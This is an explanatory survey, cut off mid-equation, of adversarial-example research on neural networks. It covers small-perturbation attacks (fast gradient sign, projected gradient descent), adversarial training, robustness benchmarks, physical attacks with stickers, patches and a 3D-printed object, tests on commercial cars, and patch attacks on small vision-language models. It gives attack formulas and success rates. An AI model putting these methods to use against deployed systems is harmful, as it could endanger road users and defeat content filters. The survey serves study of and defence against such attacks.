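# Adversarial inputs from unusual distributions as a threat to deployed neural networks

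## Background: training distributions, attackers and the small-perturbation attacks of 2013 to 2017

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed or chosen to make a machine-learning model err. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) traces the first instances to 2004, when people wrote emails to evade spam filters. The subject grew into a large research field after 2013, when researchers found that neural networks with excellent test scores misread images after changes too small for a person to notice. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the literature at more than 3,000 papers.

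Most of that work concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A modern classifier is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by training, in which an algorithm runs the network on a large collection of labelled examples, computes a score for how wrong the answers are (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The goal is to do well on new inputs, and deep networks do so as long as those inputs resemble the training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the simplest example of failure in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*: a cat-and-dog classifier trained without pictures of fish cannot classify one as a fish. CSET adds that people cannot always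 guess which inputs will differ from the training data in a way that matters to the network, which gives attackers an opportunity.

### Average error and worst-case error

The training distribution, P, is the pattern of inputs that a model's training data came from, including how often each kind of input occurs. In use, the model receives inputs from a different distribution, Q. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and an input of a kind that was rare or absent in training is an out-of-distribution input. In the simplest kind of shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a network may receive many more images of cats in fog than it did in training, but the correct label for them is still "cat".

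Write f(x) for the class that the network assigns to an input x, and y for the correct class. Three quite different numbers can then pass for "the error rate":

- Average error under P is $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)\neq y]$, the share of ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong. A standard test estimates it from examples that the engineers held back from training.
- Average error under Q is $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}[f(x)\neq y]$, the same share under the conditions of actual use.
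- Worst-case error over S, where S is the set of inputs that an attacker may supply, is $\max_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]$. It equals 1 if S contains even one input on which the network is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network's error set, all the inputs it gets wrong, accounts for one in a million ordinary inputs. Someone who sends it a thousand photographs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing any mistake. A service that handles ten million photographs a day makes around ten mistakes, scattered among its users. If conditions change so that inputs in the error set become a thousand times as common, average error under Q rises to one in a thousand, which is still tolerable for many purposes. But an attacker who finds a single input in the error set can send it repeatedly and make every query fail, because an ordinary classifier computes the same answer whenever it receives the same input.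 Provided the attacker was free to send that input, the worst-case error was 1 all along, and no test of average error would have revealed it.

A low average error rate only makes the search for an error longer. An attacker who draws ordinary inputs at random needs about a million tries to find one, and whether that is feasible depends on the resources each try takes. The attacks of 2013 to 2017 matter because they made this search short.

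### Threat models

Worst-case error means little until someone specifies S. An attacker who may replace a picture of a cat with any picture at all, and who counts every change of answer as a success, can defeat a perfect classifier. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. This reason applies even to people with no interest in security.

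*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed whenever the network's answer is wrong (f(x) ≠ y), from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose. A vandal may be satisfied with any error, but an impostor at a face-recognition gate needs to be identified as somebody with access.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the target network. A white-box attacker has its parameters and full details of any defence. A black-box attacker lacks these, and must either send queries and study the answers or build an attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access in between, and a "no-box" attacker who has no direct access. Most academic tests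 assume white-box access, even though few companies publish everything about their systems. According to the paper, this is because white-box attacks are the strongest and so give the most accurate measure of a defence, and because a system that relies on secrecy becomes vulnerable once the secret gets out.

S and any limits on computing time or the number of queries mostly determine what the attacker can do. Attacks also differ in when they happen. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes poisoning, which corrupts the training data, from evasion, which manipulates only the inputs to the finished model. The image attacks that began in 2013 are evasion attacks.

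Even within evasion, "unusual input" covers situations that call for different measurements. A website's filter for pictures of banned goods, for example, may begin to miss things when a new phone comes out whose camera tints everything slightly yellow. Nobody intends this, so the relevant measure is average error under Q. Croce and colleagues likewise score networks by average accuracy on images with naturally occurring defects. A seller, however, may photograph the goods from a hundred angles and post the one picture that the filter lets through. Every photograph is genuine and unedited, and the seller attacks only by choosing among them, so what matters is whether the error set contains any photograph that the seller could take. Another seller may run a program that alters a picture's pixels until the filter passes it, in which case S includes images that no camera would produce. A filter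 with low average error can fail against both sellers, and one hardened against pixel-editing may still miss goods photographed from certain angles.

### Small perturbations, 2013 to 2016

Early work on attacks against image networks concentrated on pixel-editing, and on a very restricted form of it. A small-perturbation attack may change a correctly handled input only within a fixed small distance. For an image x, the permitted set is

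$$S(x)=\{x' : \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon\}$$

where the double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Hence the other common name, norm-bounded perturbation. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, with every pixel value as a coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of ε lets the attacker alter the whole image as long as no value moves by more than ε. The attraction of such a rule is that nobody has to argue about the right answer: if ε is small enough, a picture of a horse remains a picture of a horse.

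Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong class t, find the smallest perturbation r that makes the network answer t:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=t,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the m pixel values within its legal range. The problem generally can't be solved exactly, so they used a standard optimisation algorithm to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for class t. They adjusted the weight to find a small perturbation that still made the network classify the image as t.

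The attack worked on every network and image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, classified a series of subtly altered photographs as ostriches. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. So the size of a change is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues described the attacked images as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits. A perturbed photograph looks normal, but it is an unusual input because the training distribution practically never produces its particular pattern of pixel changes.

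The perturbations also transferred between networks. When digits were altered to fool one network, with an average distortion of 0.065, a smaller network of the same general type misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise with a distortion of 0.3, more than four times as strong, caused an error rate of 5%. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute network, create perturbations that fool it, and use them against the target.

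The optimisation of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which they derived from a calculation about linear models. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products, giving the score $w^\top x$. Add a perturbation η and the score changes by $w^\top\eta$. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the attacker does best to push every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

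$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad w^\top\eta=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

Here m is the average size of a weight. The change in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the limit ε stays fixed. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 0.007, the score moves by about 10.5. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstrations, an ε of 0.007 matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equal in size, random changes would typically move the score by εm√n, or about 0.03. By matching the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the attacker makes the effect nearly 400 times larger.

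A deep network is not a linear model, but the gradient of its loss says how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and the same recipe then applies:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method. It costs about as much as one step of training. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a fairly large change but one that leaves the digits legible, a network of a then-current design (a "maxout" network) misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

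The method has held up better than the linear explanation for it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still described that explanation as generally accepted. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the line from an image to its attacked version than in random directions, which is not what the explanation predicts.

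*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single fixed, nearly invisible pattern to natural photographs changes a network's answer on most of them, and that the same pattern often works on other networks. This made attacks even easier, because an attacker who has found such a pattern can reuse it on new images.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried to defend the network by training it on attacked digits with their correct labels. Half of the loss came from ordinary digits and half from attacked ones. Error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped. Error stayed between 86% and 91%, as one would expect if random noise rarely moves a digit into the small regions of input space where the network misclassifies it.

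But a defence against a one-step attack may be only that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that at larger values of ε a network trained on one-step attacks simply overfits to them, and has no resistance to an attacker who takes several steps. Their own attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the permitted set and repeats

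$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

Each round computes the gradient, moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. To check whether the attack was missing perturbations with higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better, and that a network able to withstand this one would therefore withstand the others.

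That conjecture is what gives their training method its appeal. They wrote the goal as a contest between attacker and trainer:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the most damaging version of each image that the attacker is permitted to make, and the outer minimization chooses parameters that keep the loss low on those images. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of training images, runs projected gradient descent on each, updates the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats. This is the basic form of adversarial training. It takes a lot of computation, because every update includes a multi-step attack, and it needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues tried it on small networks, they sometimes got a network that predicted the same class for every input.

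The formula still averages over P, the training distribution, and the maximum covers only the small neighbourhood S(x) of each ordinary image. A low value therefore implies nothing about images that are not close to an ordinary one.

### CIFAR-10 from 2017 to 2026

Researchers usually test robustness with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The limit means that the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

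Mądry and colleagues trained a network that classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step white-box attack. They also measured how much it helped to hide the network from the attacker. Accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when they computed the attack on an independently trained copy and used the resulting images on the original. They called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", which seems fair, since the network misclassified more than half of the images under the 20-step attack.

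Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because an attack can only show that a network is weak. If an attack finds no damaging image, Zhao points out, the network may be robust or the search may have been poor. Computing the true robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. Some defences scramble the gradients, so that standard attacks fail even though the damaging images still exist. Adaptive attacks address this problem because they are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to defeat.

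Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, to impose some order. They run the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry. It consists of four attacks in sequence, three that use gradients and one that uses only the network's outputs, and each later attack works on the images that survived the earlier ones. Where an adaptive or otherwise stronger attack does more damage, the ranking shows the lower figure as well. The leading entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. These are some of the figures that RobustBench lists:

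| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| "k-winners-take-all" defence (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Defence with a neural differential equation (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
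| The same network with an added filter on its internal features (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The last row shows how easily a ranking like this can be misread. The added filter looks like an improvement on AutoAttack alone, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names the filtered network the most robust of all based on its 75.28% score. Under a stronger attack that avoids the filter's effect on the gradients, the filtered network scores slightly below the network the filter was meant to improve.

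Networks without adversarial training have hardly become more robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushes nearly all of these networks below 10% accuracy. With adversarial training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to 74%. The methods are still recognisably those of 2017, but the networks are much larger and use far more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million synthetic images. They estimated that with further growth robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

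In their small trial with people, human judges scored only about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the network, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fitted its original label. On pictures this small, a limit of 8/255 sometimes lets the attacker change a picture of a horse so much that people no longer call it a horse. On this evidence, the best network falls about 16 points short of human performance, rather than 26, which is still a wide gap on a task people find easy.

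Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained ones. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained networks were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust did better, but were still almost 6 points behind the best ordinary network. An operator who uses a robust network will therefore see more errors on ordinary inputs, even if attacks are rare.

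The protection is also narrow. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Rotating a picture by a few degrees hardly alters it for a human viewer, yet changes many pixel values by far more than 8. Jordan and colleagues found that networks trained against small pixel changes remained vulnerable to slight rotations and distortions of shape, and vice versa.

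## 2016 to 2026: Attacks on cameras, vehicles and commercial services

An attacker who edits a digital file controls every pixel the network receives, but one who wants to fool a car or a door camera usually controls only an object in front of the lens. A printer may get the attacker's colours wrong, the light and viewing angle change, and the camera adds noise and blur. Small perturbations are especially fragile because they depend on many tiny changes, each with the right sign at the right pixel. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so opposite changes partly cancel, and tilting the camera by a few degrees shifts the pattern onto other pixels.

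### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how much of an attack survives printing and photographing. They attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and they knew its parameters. They printed ordinary and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone, cropped the photographs automatically, and ran the classifier on the results. Each test used 102 images.

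With changes to each pixel value limited to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the fast gradient sign method lost little of its effect when the attacked images were printed and photographed. The network correctly classified 36.3% of the attacked files and 36.4% of the photographs of their printouts, compared with 79.8% of the photographs of ordinary printouts. A stronger attack, which takes many small steps towards the class that the network considers least likely, cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Printing and photographing undid 72.2% of the stronger attack's successes and 12.5% of the weaker one's.

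Kurakin and colleagues suggest that multi-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which a camera is more likely to destroy. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on most attacks, while blur, noise and image compression could undo 80% to 90% of the multi-step ones. An attack's success on a digital file is therefore a poor guide to its success on a printout.

These were also easy conditions for an attack, with indoor light and a camera pointed roughly straight at the page. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), one group argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes in viewpoint.

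### Expectation over transformation

The answer came the same year. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, stopped optimising the attack for one image and optimised its average effect over many views. Let T be a distribution of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of distance and lighting, and camera noise. For an original x and a wrong class c, the attacker looks for

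$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(c\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for class c across the views. The second penalises visible change, where d measures colour difference roughly as people perceive it and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At every step the program draws a fresh batch of transformations, computes the gradient through each, and moves in the direction of their average. Changes that help from one angle but hurt from another mostly cancel out, so the final result works from most angles. Athalye and colleagues called the method expectation over transformation.

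For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface and t includes rendering the object in a particular pose. For a fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2018) describes a 3D-printed turtle with colouring optimised to make a classifier label it a rifle, a class picked at random. In 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82%, as some other wrong class in 16%, and as a turtle in 2%. It had classified an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time. A baseball optimised for "espresso" was classified as espresso 59% of the time and correctly 10% of the time. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object, and the method doesn't guarantee misclassification from views outside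 the range used in the optimisation.

Even faint perturbations can survive printing if the attacker accounts for the distortion it causes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested perturbation limits between 2 and 16 out of 255 on six photographs. Ordinary attacks, including projected gradient descent, failed after printing. Attacks calculated to allow for this distortion reduced accuracy on the photographed prints to zero in many cases, although the same images worked poorly as attacks in digital form.

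### Spectacles, stickers and patches

Other attackers made large changes to a small area of the image instead of faint ones. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames to defeat face recognition. The frames covered only 6.5% of the pixels, according to *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), but the attacker could choose almost any colour within them. Three of the researchers wore the frames to test them against networks that they had trained to recognise their faces and whose parameters they knew. When they tried only to be mistaken for somebody else, they succeeded at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonating a particular person varied more, with one man passing as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts and another as the actor Clive Owen in 16.13%. The wearers' pose,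 distance and lighting varied little.

A road sign is harder to attack because a car approaches it from a distance. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, optimised black and white stickers using real photographs and simulated views of a stop sign, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. They placed the stickers where the sign's classification was easiest to change, and shaped them to look like street art or graffiti.

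In stationary tests at 15 combinations of angle and distance, from 5 to 40 feet away, the street-art stickers made a classifier identify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit every time. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone mounted on the car, and tested every tenth video frame. The attack succeeded on 84.8% of those frames. Against a second classifier, it succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and on 87.5% of the frames filmed from the car. Stickers that imitated graffiti succeeded in only 66.67% of stationary tests.

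Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves and knew their parameters. They also cropped every picture to the sign by hand. A car has to find the sign itself, so it needs a detector, a network that locates the objects in a scene as well as identifying them. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports that critics found the stickers did not work on the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt's group later produced a version for detectors.

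The stickers still had to go on a particular sign. The adversarial patch of Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, works in almost any scene. It adds the background image x and the patch's location l to the average:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(c\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where A pastes the transformed patch p into the image. The patch may take any colours, so the attack falls outside the small-perturbation threat model altogether. A classifier called a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers laid a printed sticker on the table, the answer became "toaster" with 99%.

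Brown and colleagues also digitally pasted patches at random places in 400 test images for each patch size. The patches worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. But patches meant for an unfamiliar network had to be considerably larger than an attack on a single known image. The printed patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

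### Traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. These were hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from recognising it. They chose the three attacks that had worked in physical tests on networks they had not been computed on, computed each on two public detectors, and drove each car past the altered signs three times. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign type.

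Twenty-eight of the 30 failed on every run. The other two succeeded on every run, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported on unfamiliar networks. The results also didn't match the published ranking of the attacks. The attack with the highest reported success rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, even though its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle. One of the two successes came from Eykholt's method, which had a reported success rate of only 18.9%.

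Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a large part of the explanation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still displayed the sign. Because such a car stores a sign after recognising it once, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. An appearing attack, in which a poster makes the car report a sign that does not exist, needs to succeed only once.

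Suppose the car has m separate chances to store a sign, and an attack works on each with probability x. Then, if the chances are independent,

$$P(\text{hiding})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{appearing})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. A test that averages success over video frames gives 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to the three hiding attacks on six public detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

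Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, although the formula is convincing. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did have it. Some attacks probably failed because a pattern computed on a public detector had no effect on the manufacturer's unknown one. Wang and colleagues could not look inside the systems, and they do not know why one car's stop-sign recognition was so weak.

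For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph, which gave them far more chances to recognise a sign than they would have in traffic. Over 30 metres, with one chance per second, the formula gives an attack with x = 0.8 a success rate of about 5% at 5 mph and 65% at 35 mph. Each combination also had only three runs, and an attack that works 30% of the time will fail in all three about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

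They did not try appearing attacks on the cars, which by their own analysis should be easier than hiding attacks. They also did not try to make a car mistake one sign for another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) did this with altered speed-limit signs, and reports that the signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. The 6.67% is therefore a fair estimate of how poorly published hiding attacks transfer, but it is not evidence that sign recognition is safe in general.

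### What attackers do in practice

Online services show a similar gap. Researchers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries for attacks that use only a classifier's answers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* ran such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than research papers suggested. The paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers test.

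In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, whose group included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, argued that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. Their material included entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients for a real attack.

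*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions. An outsider has no access to such a system's parameters and usually cannot query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. Changes that require no knowledge of the model are much easier to make.

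This evidence comes mostly from phishing and network security rather than from cameras. It may also miss gradient attacks, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed, and a file that is found may not show how the attacker made it. Still, after a decade of papers on these attacks, anyone who claims that criminals use them should now be able to cite a case.

Operators still have reason to worry about adversarial inputs, because a gradient only speeds up the search for a model's errors, and cruder searches may be good enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever version works best, and repeats. A seller who photographs banned goods from a hundred angles is running a similar search. Neither has any reason to stay within 8/255 of an ordinary image, so high robust accuracy under that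 limit gives operators little reassurance about such attacks.

### Patches against small vision-language models

Devices with cameras are also beginning to use vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and answer in text. When asked to locate a person, such a model can return the coordinates of a bounding box, a rectangle around the person. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared six detectors with five small vision-language models of between 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters.

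The researchers trained a separate patch for each of the 11 models, with full access to the model's parameters. They used 1,324 training photographs, each containing one person. They placed the patch at the centre of the person's body and made its sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. Training averaged over small rotations and changes of brightness, as in expectation over transformation. The researchers then pasted the patches into 331 held-out photographs and 999 street scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, which was recorded from moving vehicles. None of the patches had been trained on Waymo images.

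A patch also covers part of the body, which can cause an error by itself. Liang and colleagues therefore counted only images in which the model still located the person when a plain grey square of the same size covered part of the body. An attack succeeded if none of the model's boxes overlapped the true box by at least half of the area the two covered together.

On the held-back photographs, the patches succeeded against the vision-language models in 9.2% to 57.7% of cases, and against the detectors in 18.2% to 78.3%. These ranges overlap so much that knowing which family a system belongs to does little to predict how vulnerable it will be. The ranking within a family is also somewhat uncertain. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest rate, 9.2%, but rewording the request raised its rate to as much as 42.7% with the same patch.

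The models also failed in different ways. Sometimes a model returned no box, which Liang and colleagues call omission. Sometimes it put the box around the patch (substitution), or somewhere that matched neither the patch nor the person (displacement). The table combines these last two as "wrong box", with figures rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Held-back photographs: no box | Wrong box | Waymo: no box | Wrong box |
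|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 57% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 53% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B (vision-language) | 0% | 14% | 0% | 6% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (vision-language) | 1% | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny (detector that takes text requests) | 49% | 14% | 9% | 53% |
| YOLO11s (conventional detector) | 73% | 6% | 82% | 5% |

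Much of the pattern on the held-back photographs comes from how a model writes its answer. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 start a box with a special marker. The attack makes that marker improbable, and without it there is no box. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always give some, whether or not they have located the person, so the attack can only change the coordinates.

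On the Waymo images, InternVL3 mostly misplaced people instead of missing them as before. Its total failure rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but its displacement rate rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Perhaps the patch was too weak to suppress the opening marker in unfamiliar scenes but still strong enough to spoil the coordinates that followed. Grounding DINO Tiny changed in the same direction, but YOLO11s still failed mainly by returning nothing, and PaliGemma 2 failed far less often in total. InternVL3 was also a poor pedestrian detector to begin with, and its Waymo figures come from only 305 images.

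Liang and colleagues never printed or photographed the patches, and they gave the attacker full access to every model. Their percentages are therefore more comparable to Kurakin's results on digital files than to Wang's results on cars. The way the models fail may be a more useful finding than the percentages, because it affects how the rest of a machine can respond to a mistake.

An empty street and a missed pedestrian both produce no box, so a downstream system, such as the planner that steers a vehicle, cannot reliably detect an omission from the lack of output alone, contrary to what Liang and colleagues argue. But the planner can identify a possible omission if it located a pedestrian a moment earlier or has a radar reading from the same spot. Memory of the kind that Wang found in cars would help it keep track of the pedestrian while detections are missing.

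A wrong box gives the planner no such cue, because it is in the correct format and these vision-language models attach no confidence score that the planner could check. Memory might even make the error worse by preserving the false position. A box that surrounds only the patch also distorts any calculation that uses the box's size. For a pedestrian whose true box is 60 pixels wide and 150 high, the patch is 30 pixels square, so a planner that estimates distance from the box's height will place the pedestrian five times too far away.

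## 2018: Attackers who may supply any recognisable input

A seller who can try many photographs on a filter has far more freedom than the attacker in most research papers, who is given a random test image and may change it only within a small distance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty recent papers that used these rules. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no convincing example. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to start that literature with his fast gradient sign method.

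They argue that subtlety usually helps an attacker but is rarely essential. A subtle change may stay undetected for longer and be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't manage one can make an obvious change or start from another image, and a defence against subtle changes stops neither. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. Both methods work every time and require no knowledge of machine learning. An impostor at a face-recognition gate must also get past any guard on duty, and would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned spectacles.

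### Five sets of permitted inputs

Gilmer and colleagues replaced the single distance limit with five sets of inputs that an attacker might be free to supply:

| Set | What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that a person cannot detect | None that they found convincing |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast |
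| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise worn past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required content or payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

Getting a picture past a content filter is easier when the attacker can choose which picture to start with. A harasser who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person has to get that person's picture past the filter, whereas a troll who wants to post any objectionable picture can try thousands and needs only one that the filter already misses.

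The usual distance limits don't even match the set of images indistinguishable from the original. If researchers raise ε enough to allow a one-pixel sideways shift, they also allow images that look badly damaged.

The pirated broadcast is an example of a more realistic problem. Suppose someone restreams a pay-per-view boxing match, and the video site runs a model that compares each stream with the original and shuts down any that match. The pirate has to start from this fight, because it is the one the audience wants to see. The attack is untargeted, since any output other than "match" will do. The fight has to remain watchable, but nobody needs to mistake the stream for the original. Viewers want the stream to stay up, so they will tolerate odd cropping, a wide border or a camera pointed at a television. According to Gilmer and colleagues, pirates already use such tricks.

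Shrinking the picture to 80% of its size and adding a border changes nearly every pixel, many by far more than 8 out of 255, so a detector's robust accuracy under that limit does not show whether it will catch the stream. The pirate can also try again after each shutdown. If each new version independently had a 10% chance of getting through, the pirate would have an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty tries.

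### Who moves first

The site's prospects also depend on whether it can respond to the pirate's method. If the pirate chooses a method without considering the site's model, the streams form a fixed distribution, and the site can collect samples and train on them. If the pirate can study the finished model before choosing a method, the streams have no fixed distribution for the site to learn.

Let E(θ, A) be the error rate of a model with parameters θ on inputs from attack method A. Then

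$$\max_A \min_\theta E(\theta,A)\;\le\;\min_\theta \max_A E(\theta,A)$$

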